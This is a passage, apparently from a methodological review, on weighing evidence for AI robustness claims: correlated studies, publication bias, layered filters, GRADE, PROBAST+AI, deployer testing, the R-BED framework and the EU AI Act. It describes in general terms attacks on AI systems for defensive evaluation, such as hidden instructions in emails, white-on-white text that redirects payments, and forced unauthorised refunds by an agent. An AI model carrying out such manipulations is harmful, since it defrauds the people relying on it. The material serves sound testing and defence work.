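Ten papers that test on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images do not provide ten samples of photographs. If that set happens to be easy, all ten results will be too high. For $m$ equally precise studies whose errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the number of independent studies that would give an equally precise average is

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

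Ten studies with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent studies. A hundred such studies provide as much as just under 2, and adding more can't raise the figure above 2.

Studies can share a base model or attack code as well as test data. Ten defences added to the same language model may all appear to work because that model already refuses most harmful requests. Shared attack code is worse because its errors bias results in the same direction. If a standard attack program misses a kind of weakness, every defence with that weakness looks too robust, however many teams run the program. The auto_LiRPA bug likewise made proofs from two verifiers overstate robustness.

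Reviewers rarely know the correlation, so they usually can't calculate the effective number of studies. They can still report how many distinct test sets, base models and attack programs the papers used. Readers learn far more from "twelve papers, two test sets, one attack program" than from "twelve papers".

### Missing failures and missing attacks

Publication bias arises when the results of a study affect whether anyone publishes it. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defence that does nothing. Attacks succeed half the time with or without it, and each team runs 100 attacks. Each team publishes only if at most 40 of its attacks succeed. About three teams will get such a result by luck, with an average attack success rate of about 39%. A reviewer who finds these three papers will see that they closely agree that defences of this type help, and will have no way to tell from the papers that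 the other 97 studies exist.

Papers about attacks can be biased in the opposite direction, because a team that tries to break a well-known defence and fails may have nothing to publish. Tramèr and his co-authors guarded against this by reporting on every defence they had initially selected. Without such a rule, a collection of re-tests is weak evidence of the share of all defences that would fail.

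Many defences have never been re-tested, sometimes because their published code no longer runs. Suppose a review ranks ten defences that each let 10% of attacks succeed in their developers' own tests, and outsiders have since raised the rate to 60% for three of them. The other seven now rank highest, although they may be just as weak. The summary should give the outsiders' result or the words "no outside attack found" beside each defence, and should not rank the two groups together.

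Researchers can also choose datasets that favour their method. Oh, whose study of state-of-the-art claims is discussed below, cites work on forecasting by Roque and colleagues, which found that selective choice of datasets can make a large share of methods appear to be the best. If a paper used four datasets and its rivals used eight, for example, a reviewer can look for a reason for the difference.

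### Three filters in a row

The same false assumption of independence appears when developers combine defences. Suppose an email has to pass three filters, each of which misses 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all three miss an attack with probability $0.05^3 = 0.000125$, or 0.0125%. In general, the calculation is

$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(\text{1 misses}) \times P(\text{2 misses} \mid \text{1 missed}) \times P(\text{3 misses} \mid \text{1 and 2 missed})$$

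The last two probabilities are 5% only if attacks that get past one filter are no more likely than other attacks to get past the next. This is probably false for filters trained on similar examples. In the extreme case where all the filters miss the same attacks, the combined rate is 5%, the same as for one filter.

Even a small overlap in what the filters miss can make the calculation badly wrong. Suppose 1% of attacks are in a language that none of the filters can read, and the filters fail independently on the rest. Each filter still misses 5% of attacks overall, but the combined miss rate is about 1.01%, roughly 80 times the rate found by multiplying their individual miss rates. The 1.01% applies only to attackers who don't know about the language, since anyone who finds out will use it every time and always get through.

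Testers can learn the combined rate only by attacking the three filters together. To support an upper limit of 0.0125%, they would need about 24,000 independent attacks with no successes, and the limit would apply only to attacks chosen in the same way. To support a claim about attackers who study the filters, testers have to search for inputs that defeat all three at once.

### What a higher mean score leaves out

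Many papers compare systems by their mean score over a set of tasks and call the winner "state of the art". In *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Oh (2026) reports that between 20% and 41% of accepted papers at six major AI conferences in 2025 used the phrase in their abstracts. Oh argues that readers take the phrase to imply more than a higher mean score, and uses three checks to test whether the scores support what readers infer.

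For each task $d$, let $\delta_d$ be the winner's advantage over the other model, with negative numbers where it does worse. The checks are:

- Effect size. The mean of the $\delta_d$ divided by their standard deviation must be above 0.2.
- Win rate. The winner must do better on more than 60% of the tasks.
- Breakdown point. Reversing the lead must require removing more than 20% of the tasks, starting with the winner's best ones.

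An effect size of 0.2 in the formula means that the gap is a fifth of the variation between tasks. Oh says that such a gap "only slightly exceeds" the variation, so the check is more lenient than this description suggests.

If two models are tested on five datasets and the differences are +10, −1, −1, −1 and −1, the mean difference is $(10 - 4)/5 = 1.2$ in favour of the first model. The standard deviation is about 4.9, so the effect size is 0.24, and the first model passes that check. But its win rate is only 20%. Removing the dataset with the +10 changes the mean difference to −1, which puts the second model ahead. Because removing one dataset out of five reverses the result, the breakdown point is exactly 20%, which fails Oh's test.

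Oh took up to 20 of the top models from each of ten benchmarks and applied the checks to every pair. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model with the better mean failed each check.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Effect size | Win rate | Breakdown point | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (exam questions) | 57 | 23% | 34% | 35% | 39% |
| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 22% | 39% | 36% | 44% |
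| Open ASR (speech recognition) | 8 | 30% | 35% | 32% | 46% |
| Open VLM (images and text) | 29 | 26% | 21% | 41% | 42% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 22% | 34% | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena, two classes | 30 | 28% | 38% | 59% | 61% |
| TabArena, several classes | 8 | 44% | 42% | 52% | 59% |
| TabArena, numerical predictions | 13 | 3% | 47% | 55% | 58% |
| TSFM-Bench, absolute error (forecasting) | 72 | 29% | 46% | 57% | 62% |
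| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 55% | 60% | 75% | 75% |

Of all 1,702 pairs, 891 (52%) failed at least one check, and Oh bases the statement that more than half of top-model comparisons lack some expected property on this figure. On four of the ten benchmarks, fewer than half of the pairs failed. The overall failure rate also depends on the thresholds, and falls to 49% if a model needs to win on only half of the tasks. Oh writes that the rate stays above 50% on all ten benchmarks when any one threshold is relaxed, but the paper's table for this case shows rates as low as 35%.

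The study also illustrates the problem of shared parts. Its ten benchmarks come from seven leaderboards, because TabArena appears three times and TSFM-Bench twice. The two TSFM-Bench rows cover the same models and datasets but use different error measures. The 72 "tasks" are 18 datasets, each tested at several forecasting distances.

Failures were most common among the top models, where claims of superiority matter most. On HELM MMLU, 53% of pairs among the top 10 models failed a check, compared with 20% among the top 60. The failure rate was no lower when Oh used more of the MMLU subjects (30% with 7 subjects and 39% with all 57), and Oh concluded that more tasks won't solve the problem. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because all three checks describe how a model's advantage varies between tasks, and adding similar tasks gives a better estimate of that variation without reducing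 it. More tasks do help to show that a difference isn't due to chance. A standard significance test found a significant difference in 75% of the MMLU pairs, but in only 7% to 9% of pairs on the two benchmarks with eight datasets.

Someone who needs a model for an even mix of all five datasets in the example should still choose the first model, because its mean is higher. Oh accepts this and asks only that authors write "achieves lowest average error" when that is all they have shown. For robustness claims, the checks are useful when the tasks are ordinary variations such as blur, fog and noise, but not when they are attacks, because the attacker picks the worst case and the mean hardly matters.

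### How medicine rates a body of evidence

According to Oh, medicine solved a similar problem by separating the quality of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. The method, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rates how far readers can trust a combined result. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from NHMRC, Australia's main funder of health research, describes the procedure.

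Two people independently rate the evidence for each outcome, then discuss their ratings. For a question about treatment, evidence from trials starts at "high" and evidence from observational studies, in which researchers watch what happens without assigning treatments, starts at "low". The raters then consider five possible problems. Each of the first four in the table can lower the rating by one or two levels. Publication bias can lower it by one, and only if they strongly suspect it. The raters can also raise a rating in some circumstances. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means that the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means that the true effect is probably substantially different from the estimate.

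| Problem | What it means | Examples from robustness studies |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | The way researchers ran the studies pushes the results in one direction | Nobody adapted the attacks to the defence; a guardrail read text it wouldn't receive in use |
| Inconsistency | Results differ by more than chance would explain, and nobody knows why | The same filter stops 95% of attacks in one laboratory and 60% in another |
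| Indirectness | The studies answer a somewhat different question | Tests on small photographs, for a claim about road signs |
| Imprecision | The margin of error includes values that would lead to different decisions | 30 of 500 attacks got through, and the highest acceptable rate is 5% |
| Publication bias | Unpublished results probably differ from published ones | Only developers report on their defences, and every report is favourable |

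Risk of bias is often easier to judge in robustness studies than in medicine, because the direction of the bias is known. A weak attack can make a system look more robust than it is but never less, provided the testers count successful attacks correctly. Studies with weak attacks can therefore still provide evidence of failure. NHMRC recommends removing doubtful studies to see whether the estimate changes. For attack tests, that means comparing the combined result with and without the studies that used only fixed attacks.

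Differences between studies lower a GRADE rating only if they remain unexplained. If fixed attacks succeed 5% of the time and adaptive ones 60%, the type of attack explains the difference, and the reviewer should report the two results separately instead of combining them into one with a lower rating. Reviewers usually measure inconsistency with $I^2$, the estimated share of the variation between results that is due to real differences rather than chance. It does not measure how large those differences are. Suppose two studies test a classifier on separate sets of 10,000 images and find accuracies of 80% and 82%. $I^2$ is about 92%, because with so many images, chance alone would rarely produce even a two-point gap. If two studies with 100 images each find 70% and 80%, $I^2$ is about 63%, although the gap is five times as wide. Reviewers should therefore report the range of results as well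 as $I^2$.

Reviewers need a threshold from the person who will use the result to judge imprecision. With 30 successes in 500 attack emails, the 95% interval for the attack success rate against the invented email filter runs from about 4% to 8%. This is precise enough if the highest acceptable rate is 10%, but not if it is 5%. The emails also come from only five templates, so the interval understates the uncertainty about other templates.

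NHMRC lists warning signs of publication bias in health research, including small studies, industry sponsorship and a recent topic on which positive findings appear first. Much of the literature on defences for language models has all three, so it is reasonable to suspect publication bias there, but these signs don't show how many results are missing.

### Tools for judging risk of bias

GRADE requires a judgement about risk of bias but leaves the details to other tools. The main one for AI in medicine is PROBAST+AI, which Moons, Damen and colleagues (2025) introduced to replace a 2019 version. It is for models that predict health outcomes, and has 16 questions about a model's development and 18 about its evaluation. Both sets cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome, and the analysis. The tool's glossary defines hazards such as data leakage,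 where development data get into the test and usually make the model look better than it is.

In *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a systematic review, the reviewers answered each of the tool's questions on a scale from yes to no, or with "no information", and then rated the risk in each area as low, high or unclear. One high-risk area made the overall rating high. This strictness makes sense because a sound analysis can't make up for leaked test data.

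PROBAST+AI rates individual models rather than whole papers, as *AI-Driven Predictive Models of Early Recurrence of HCC After Surgical Resection* explains. This fits an evidence record, which also covers only one claim.

Not every reviewer has adopted the new version. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* kept the older one, partly because many of the studies it reviews predate the update and omit details such as how they prevented leakage. It says a full assessment "would be dominated by underreporting rather than demonstrated bias". The concern is fair, but those details are missing whichever version a reviewer uses. A reviewer can mark them as unclear, which tells readers that the study may be sound but that nobody can check.

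None of PROBAST+AI's four areas covers attackers, so a reviewer would have to add questions for attack tests. These could include whether the testers adapted the attack to the defence and fixed the number of attempts in advance, whether the defence used only the information it would receive in use, and whether a person checked the recorded successes. The evidence record already contains the answers to most of these questions.

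### A "moderate" rating that doesn't hold up

Sadeghi, Ourang and colleagues (2025) applied GRADE to AI studies in their review *Performance of artificial intelligence on cervical vertebral maturation assessment* (*BMC Oral Health*). The AI systems use the shape of the neck bones in an X-ray to estimate how far a young patient has grown, which helps orthodontists time treatment. The review includes 25 studies and pools 12 of them, which tested 28 models. Pooled sensitivity, the share of patients at a given growth stage whom the models identified correctly, ranged from 0.64 for the third of six stages to 0.87 for the first. $I^2$ was over 97%.

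Sadeghi and colleagues rated the evidence as moderate. Their GRADE table contains three adjustments:

| Reason | Judgement | Change in level |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Serious | −1 |
| Inconsistency | Very serious | −2 |
| Very strong association | Diagnostic odds ratio above 5 | +2 |

Starting from "high", these adjustments give a rating of "moderate". In the footnote on inconsistency, "was upgraded by 2 levels" must be a mistake for "downgraded", because only a downgrade gives that rating. Without the two-level upgrade for a strong association, the rating would be very low.

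The case for those two levels is weak. A diagnostic odds ratio divides the odds of a positive result among people with the condition by the odds among people without it. A test that correctly classifies 70% of people with the condition and 70% of people without it has a ratio of $(0.7/0.3)/(0.3/0.7)$, or about 5.4. A threshold of 5 would therefore count a mediocre test as a very strong one. Cochrane's *update on gradepro table* gives model wording for such footnotes, and its example of an upgrade is for precise estimates from observational studies without risk of bias or other important limitations. The reviewers themselves judged the dental studies to have a serious risk of bias. *Evaluation of the use of GRADE in dentistry systematic reviews*, a plan for checking how dental reviews use the method, would count any upgrade as inappropriate.

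The table has other weaknesses. Its footnote on bias lists 17 studies with a high or unclear risk, but that is the count for all 25 studies. Of the 12 that supplied the pooled figures, 9 had a high or unclear risk. The table also gives one rating for all six stages, although under GRADE each outcome should have its own, and the models were clearly worse at the third stage than at the first. Finally, the results for the 28 models from these 12 studies are not independent, since researchers who compare several models usually run them on the same X-rays.

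A rating of "moderate" means that the true performance is probably close to the pooled estimate, but the accuracy of one family of models on ordinary X-rays ranged from 0.57 to 0.95 across studies. The systems may still be useful, but a clinic that adopted one would have little idea where in that range the system's accuracy would fall.

### Should robustness reviews use GRADE?

*Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses*, a guide for researchers from Virginia Tech University Libraries, notes that GRADE was developed for the health sciences, which is an obvious objection to using it for AI research. Its starting levels do not fit attack tests, which are neither treatment trials nor observational studies of patients. The five problems it checks for are more general, because any reader of combined results needs to know whether the studies were biased, inconsistent, indirect, imprecise or selectively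 published. NHMRC lists published versions of the method for diagnostic tests, animal studies and economic evidence.

GRADE's creators also object to adaptations. According to the GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?*, many systems for grading evidence cause confusion, and "modified GRADE approaches" add to it. The group's 2016 criteria repeat the point and set conditions for saying that a review used GRADE. NHMRC gives similar advice but allows a different systematic approach if neither GRADE nor a published version fits. Reviewers of robustness claims can follow that advice by considering the five problems under their own rules, written before they see the results, and by not calling their ratings GRADE. Readers would then not assume that "moderate" means what it does in a medical guideline.

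Proofs are the hardest evidence to fit in, because GRADE rates confidence in an estimate and a theorem isn't an estimate. A correct proof about one network doesn't become less certain because another network gave a different result, and it has no sampling error unless the method itself uses random samples. "Moderate confidence in the theorem" would only make sense as a judgment about whether the proof contains a mistake. The solution is to leave proofs out of the ratings. Readers of a proved claim need a list of its assumptions and the support for each. The ratings can then apply to any assumption that rests on tests, such as one about how often attacks survive random changes to their text.

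The dental review shows that following the format does not guarantee a sound rating. But because Sadeghi and colleagues published their reasons, readers can see that the rating depends on one doubtful upgrade. Readers could not have checked the judgement if the review had simply called the evidence "encouraging".

### When pooling is justified

Pooling makes sense when several studies measured the same quantity and their errors are at least partly independent. For robustness, the studies should match on all five parts of the claim and use attackers with the same knowledge and budget. Suppose a second laboratory sends the five published templates through the same version of the email filter in 300 new emails, and 14 get through. The developers found that 30 out of 500 got through, so the pooled rate is 44 out of 800, or 5.5%. Pooling gives a more precise estimate for these five templates but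 no better evidence about other templates.

Studies of different hospitals or user groups never match exactly. A reviewer can still pool them if readers want the average over such places and the places are a reasonable sample. The reviewer should report the average with a prediction interval, which shows where the result for the next place is likely to fall. Losses on external data varied widely in the radiology review covered earlier, so a hospital deciding whether to buy such a system needs that range more than it needs the average.

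A reviewer can combine bounds on the same network, with the same test images and perturbation set, by taking the lowest accuracy under attack as the upper bound and the highest certified accuracy as the lower bound. If two attacks leave 75% and 70% accuracy, and two verifiers certify 55% and 60%, robust accuracy is between 60% and 70%. With results for each image, the reviewer may be able to narrow the range further by including in the lower bound every image that either verifier certified and excluding from the upper bound every image on which either attack succeeded.

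In other cases, listing the results is better than pooling them. The next table does this for the invented email filter. It includes the second laboratory's test and another invented test, in which an outside team designed attacks for this filter and got 61 of 100 past it. The user of the review will accept an attack success rate of at most 5%.

| Class | Scope | Evidence | Result | Main limits | Conclusion |
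|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | Hidden instructions from five published templates, in English | 2 studies, 800 emails, the same templates in both | 5.5% got through (95% interval about 4–7%) | The interval includes 5%; no other templates | Low confidence in any verdict on the 5% limit |
| Measured | Attackers who know the filter | 1 study, 100 emails, an outside team | 61% got through | One team; better attacks may exist | High confidence that the rate is above 5%; low confidence in the exact figure |
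| Measured | Harmless emails, in English | 1 study, 500 emails, by the developers | 4% blocked | The developers chose the emails | Low confidence for another company's emails |
| Proved | Any edit to one character of the text that the filter reads | 1 theorem, applied to 1,000 emails | 82% certified, before the recount for rounding | Nobody else has checked the script; the theorem doesn't cover edits to encoded messages | No confidence level; true if its assumptions hold |
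| Unevaluated | New languages | None | None | No tests and no proof | No conclusion |

The table has no overall score, and the two rows on attacks stay separate, because a combined success rate would depend on how many attempts the outside team made. Adding the rows together would give 105 successes in 900 attempts, or 11.7%. If the outside team had made 1,000 attempts at the same success rate, the total would be 654 in 1,800, or 36%, even though the filter would be the same.

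Virginia Tech University Libraries advise authors to state the level of certainty wherever a result appears, including the abstract. For the filter, the abstract could read: "Attackers who knew the filter got 61 of 100 emails past it (one study; high confidence that the rate exceeds 5%)." Anyone who copies this sentence into another review also copies the conditions attached to the result.

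## What deployers should require before relying on a claim

A deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system and bears the consequences of its failures. Sound evidence can still be insufficient for a particular deployer, because the published test used different documents from the deployer's, tested an older version of the system, or found a higher failure rate than the deployer can tolerate.

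### Writing the deployer's own claim

The deployer should write down the claim it needs before it reads the vendor's. Otherwise it can easily accept whatever the vendor happened to test. The deployer's claim has the same five parts as any other robustness claim.

A hypothetical insurance company wants software to read repair invoices and pass the amount and account number to its payment system. The company receives 10,000 documents a day and tolerates one failure in 1,000. A failure occurs when the software gets the amount or account number wrong and doesn't flag the document as unreadable. The table compares the company's claim with the vendor's published test.

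| Part of the claim | What the company needs | What the vendor tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Reader, version 3.2 | Reader, version 3.1 | Different version |
| Behaviour required | Right amount and account number, or a flag | Right amount, or a flag | Account numbers |
| Acceptance criterion | At most 1 failure in 1,000 | None set beforehand; 3 failures in 5,000 | The result is too uncertain |
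| Changes covered | Customers' documents: 85% scans, 15% phone photographs | Office scans | Photographs |
| Who or what chooses the change | Customers, including a few fraudsters | Chance | Attackers |

The vendor's failure rate of 0.06% is below the company's limit of 0.1%. But with only three failures, the 95% upper limit is about 0.16%, so the true rate could be too high even for office scans. The claim is still unevaluated for the company's purposes, but the published result makes a local test worth paying for. Three failures in 50 documents would have ruled the product out.

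Some gaps between the tested conditions and the deployer's own are harmless. If the vendor had tested only crumpled, badly lit photographs, the company could reasonably expect fewer failures on clean scans. It should write down why it thinks the tested conditions were at least as hard as its own, so that others can check the reasoning.

### What to ask for

| Evidence | What to request | When to rely on it |
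|---|---|---|
| Measured, ordinary variation | Test conditions, counts, exclusions, and the date when the testers set the threshold | The conditions match, the testers set the threshold before the test, and the upper confidence limit is no higher than the threshold |
| Measured, attackers | Who attacked, what they knew, what they changed to suit the defence, and their budget | The testers studied this defence, had at least the resources the deployer expects of real attackers, and stayed within the tolerated success rate |
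| Proved | The exact property and perturbation set, the verifier's version and known bugs, and the precision, software and hardware | The property and changes are the ones the deployer needs, and the proof covers the network and arithmetic in use |
| Unevaluated | The vendor's reasons for expecting the claim to hold | A local test supports it; otherwise, not at all |

A threshold set after the test means little, because a vendor whose upper limit is 0.16% can then say the target was 0.2%. The upper limit also has to fall within the deployer's own tolerance, whatever target the vendor chose.

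The requests about proofs are needed because a theorem about a network may not hold for the program that runs it. A deployer without specialists can at least ask the vendor to state the theorem in one plain sentence. If that sentence were "No change of up to 2 brightness steps per pixel alters the amount read from these 4,000 invoices", the insurance company would know that the proof doesn't cover a photograph taken at an angle.

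A deployer avoids relying on an unevaluated claim by designing the service to work even if the claim is false. If the vendor says that the invoice reader works on handwriting but has never tested this, the company can have its staff read handwritten invoices instead.

### Testing the document service

The insurance company runs its own test on documents drawn at random from several weeks of post, and staff read each one to find the right answer. The company needs 2,995 documents with no failures to support a limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, using the formula for clean trials.

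A test this small would reject many good systems. Suppose the reader's true failure rate is one in 2,000, twice as good as the company needs. It still has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 documents without a failure. A larger test can allow a few failures and support the same limit:

| Documents tested | Failures allowed | Chance that this reader passes | Staff time at two minutes per document |
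|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 100 hours |
| 7,752 | 3 | 46% | 258 hours |
| 17,000 | 10 | 76% | 567 hours |

The company has to choose a row before it starts. The figures also assume that failures are independent, but invoices from the same garage share a layout, so a sample drawn mostly from a few large garages provides less evidence than its size suggests.

Passing also doesn't mean every group of customers gets the same reliability. A random sample of 2,995 documents contains about 450 photographs. If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate for photographs is still about 0.67%, or ten failures among the 1,500 photographs received daily. A company that wants the one-in-1,000 limit to hold for customers who send photographs has to test 2,995 photographs.

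Testing on random documents provides almost no evidence about fraud, because someone who discovers that white text on a white background changes the account number will use the trick on every invoice. The company therefore needs a separate claim, such as "no sender can redirect a payment", and people who will try to break it. It could give an outside team ten days, the vendor's documentation and permission to submit invoices. One redirected payment would refute the claim. If the team fails, the company has evidence that attackers with similar skill and ten days to try would also fail.

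### Living with up to ten failures a day

At this volume, a failure rate of one in 1,000 means an average of ten failures a day, or 3,650 a year. A system can pass the test and still fail this often. Even if the average holds steady, about one day in 20 would have 16 or more failures. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the failures do, since ten invoices underpaid by a few cents are a nuisance, but ten payments to strangers may be a serious loss.

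The company can limit the harm without improving the reader. Ordinary code can compare each account number with the one on file for that garage, and staff can approve large payments before they go out. In his R-BED framework, Srivastava would give credit for such safeguards only after tests show that they work. He notes that approval can become a formality, so he would test it by planting known errors in the reviewers' normal workload. If staff approve 20 of 100 planted errors, the company can estimate that they catch about 80% of errors like these.

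Monitoring is hard when failures are rare. Suppose staff check 100 random documents a day. If a faulty update raises the failure rate to 5%, they will almost certainly notice the same day. If the rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, they will find one failure every five days on average instead of one every ten, and it could take months to be confident that anything has changed. Complaints from garages and payments rejected by banks may reveal the problem sooner, so the company should count those too.

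It also needs a fallback for when the reader has to be switched off. Reading all 10,000 documents by hand is unrealistic because it would take more than 40 full-time staff. Returning to an earlier version, which Owotogbe and colleagues list as a possible response, is more realistic if the company has kept that version available and its test results still apply. Otherwise, the company could have staff read urgent invoices by hand and delay the rest.

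### Claim statuses and independence in R-BED

R-BED, which Srivastava published as a preprint dated 5 November 2026, turns this kind of reasoning into a record with fixed rules. Each important claim gets one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | Example from the document service |
|---|---|---|
| Supported (bounded) | Adequate evidence, but only for the stated versions, population, period and conditions | No failures in 2,995 random documents |
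| Refuted | Valid evidence shows a violation | The outside team redirects a payment |
| Unresolved | The evidence is missing, too uncertain or otherwise inadequate | The vendor's 3 failures in 5,000 |
| Not applicable | A written reason explains why the claim doesn't matter here | Robustness to background noise in speech |

A claim's class ("measured", "proved" or "unevaluated") depends only on the evidence, while its status also depends on the deployer's threshold. For example, the vendor's result would support a limit of one failure in 500 for office scans but leaves a limit of one in 1,000 unresolved.

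Srivastava also grades how far the people who produced the evidence are from those who build or run the system:

- I0: the team that builds or operates it
- I1: a separate team in the same reporting line
- I2: an independent function in the organisation, with its own reporting line
- I3: an outside party with no commercial dependence on the outcome

Under these definitions, a test by the insurance company's own operations team is I0, even though the team has no stake in the vendor's sales. The record should state whether the testers are independent of both the vendor and the operating team. Under R-BED, I0 evidence alone isn't enough for systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm.

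After a claim is given a status, deployers still have to decide whether to deploy, restrict, escalate, remediate or stop. Srivastava illustrates this with an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In 25 forced attempts, no refund above the permitted amount went through, but the upper bound on the failure rate was 13.7%, above the 10% threshold, so the claim stayed unresolved. After the developers added an independent check, 60 attempts without a failure lowered the bound to 6%. The agent still got only a restricted trial on 5% of requests for 30 days, because nobody had evidence from realistic use that it would never complete an unauthorised refund.

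Srivastava's figure of 29 clean trials for a 10% limit comes from a one-sided confidence bound, but his worked example uses two-sided intervals, which are stricter. A deployer who copies the example after 29 clean trials would get an upper limit of 11.9% and miss the 10% limit. Two-sided intervals require 36 clean trials for that limit, and 3,688 instead of 2,995 for a limit of one in 1,000. Either method is defensible if the deployer chooses it before the test.

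Nobody has shown that R-BED improves decisions. Srivastava proposes seven validation studies and reports that none has been run. His software implements part of the method, but its tests show only that the code follows the written rules. The statuses are a sensible way to keep records, but an organisation that adopts the whole framework would be among the first to test it.

### What practitioners want from robustness audits

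Auditors assess whether the available evidence supports a claim, so their task overlaps heavily with the deployer's. Owotogbe and colleagues kept 74 studies from 2,890 records and derived from them 43 requirements, in 16 categories, for any method of auditing robustness. For example, auditors should state the audit's scope and exclusions, disclose who chose and paid them, and explain how limited access weakens their conclusion.

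They then asked practitioners to rate each requirement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The 128 valid responses produced 5,504 ratings, of which 81.20% were "agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers counted a requirement as strongly supported if it had at least 75% agreement, and 41 of the 43 met that threshold. After the survey, comments from two participants led them to add a 44th requirement, about models, data and services from outside suppliers. Participants therefore did not rate it.

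The 81.20% is a share of ratings, not of people, and it measures whether practitioners like the requirements. The researchers invited 1,720 people, found partly by searching GitHub for robustness projects, and 8.31% responded. Respondents were probably more interested in robustness audits than most people who work with AI. The study didn't test whether audits that meet the requirements catch more failures, and Owotogbe and colleagues say the requirements' effectiveness in real audits is unknown. A deployer can use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten something, but meeting all 44 requirements doesn't show that a vendor's system is robust.

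### What EU law demands

In the European Union, Article 15 of the AI Act sets legal robustness requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment and medical devices (text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page). These systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backup systems or plans for failing safely. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later training.

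The Article covers attacks under cybersecurity. It requires systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour, with measures "where appropriate" against tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A supplier's statement about "robustness" under the Act may therefore not cover attacks, so a deployer should ask about both robustness and cybersecurity.

The main duty falls on the provider, which is roughly the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market. Owotogbe and colleagues note that Article 16 makes providers responsible for compliance, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that deployers, too, must take technical and organisational measures within their own area of responsibility.

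An amendment postponed these obligations in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. It also describes a grace period for some systems already on the market, so a deployer of an older system should ask its supplier whether and when the duties will apply.

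Article 15 of the EU AI Act gives no figure for an appropriate level of robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the article. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the technical detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, robustness is among the subjects for which the Commission requested standards, and a provider that follows a harmonised standard can benefit from a presumption that its system meets the matching legal requirement.

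The robustness standard was not ready by the summer of 2026. The European committee first drafted accuracy and robustness together as prEN 18229-2, and comments on that draft closed on 6 January, according to Serbia's standards institute, ISS. By July, prEN 18229-2 was the number of a draft on transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. Its list of the committee's major standards and drafts includes none with "robustness" in the title. Accuracy now has its own draft, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page shows a German project for it starting only on 4 August. In its guide, written before the change, AESIA still tells readers to expect the robustness rules in prEN 18229-2.

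EN 18286, a related standard on quality management, was approved in June, but iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) page then listed it as not harmonised. The standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so a certificate for it wouldn't show how often the provider's product fails.

According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the standards bodies can also now skip the final vote on a draft that gets a positive result in its public enquiry, and leave the comments for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out. Even a perfect standard wouldn't replace the deployer's own threshold, because a legally compliant system can still misread more than one invoice in 1,000. The insurance company's reader probably isn't high-risk, in which case the company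 can't rely on Article 15.

### Voluntary frameworks and international standards

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework organises work on AI risks under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and includes monitoring after deployment. As Srivastava points out, it describes what an organisation should achieve but gives no procedure for getting from a test result to a decision. It can help a deployer assign responsibilities, but "we follow the NIST framework" is not evidence for any particular robustness claim.

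The ISO/IEC 24029 series is more specific because it covers the robustness of neural networks. Portail Qualité's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) lists a general overview from 2021 and a second part from 2023 on formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs. The second part explains how to select, apply and manage these methods, according to Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* page. If a vendor has a proved claim, a deployer could ask whether the vendor followed this guidance, but would still need the property that was proved, the perturbation set and the other details of the proof.

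### "We can't afford this"

A hundred hours of checking is a lot for a small firm, but the time needed depends on the failure rate the firm will tolerate. A limit of one in 100 requires only 299 clean documents, which take about ten hours to check. A firm that handles 50 invoices a day might accept that limit, which allows one failure every two days.

Firms can also collect evidence while they work. If staff keep reading every invoice and the software reads them too, a firm with 50 invoices a day will reach 2,995 comparisons in 60 working days, with little extra labour. The vendor must not change the software version during that time. Several firms that use the same version for similar documents could share one test, although each would need to check that its own documents resemble the shared sample.

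These replies don't work for rare, severe failures. A small clinic may need a failure rate below one in 10,000 because a failure could kill someone, and showing that would take almost 30,000 cases without a failure. The clinic can't collect that many, but it still needs the evidence. It has to rely on the system less, for example by having a doctor make each diagnosis before seeing the software's answer, or wait until someone with more patients has done the test.

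### "The vendor won't give us access"

Vendors often have reasons to withhold information, including customers' privacy and the risk of helping attackers. How much the missing information matters depends on the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish black-box access, which lets an auditor submit inputs and see outputs, from white-box access, which includes the model's internal numbers. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and the developer's own test results.

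The insurance company needs only black-box access for its test of 2,995 documents. Checking a proof usually requires more access, because someone has to run a verifier on the actual network. The vendor could let an independent laboratory do this in confidence and publish the theorem, the verifier's version and the outcome. If the vendor refuses that too, the deployer should record what it couldn't examine and treat the affected claim as unresolved, and it has no reason to pay extra for a guarantee that only the vendor can check.

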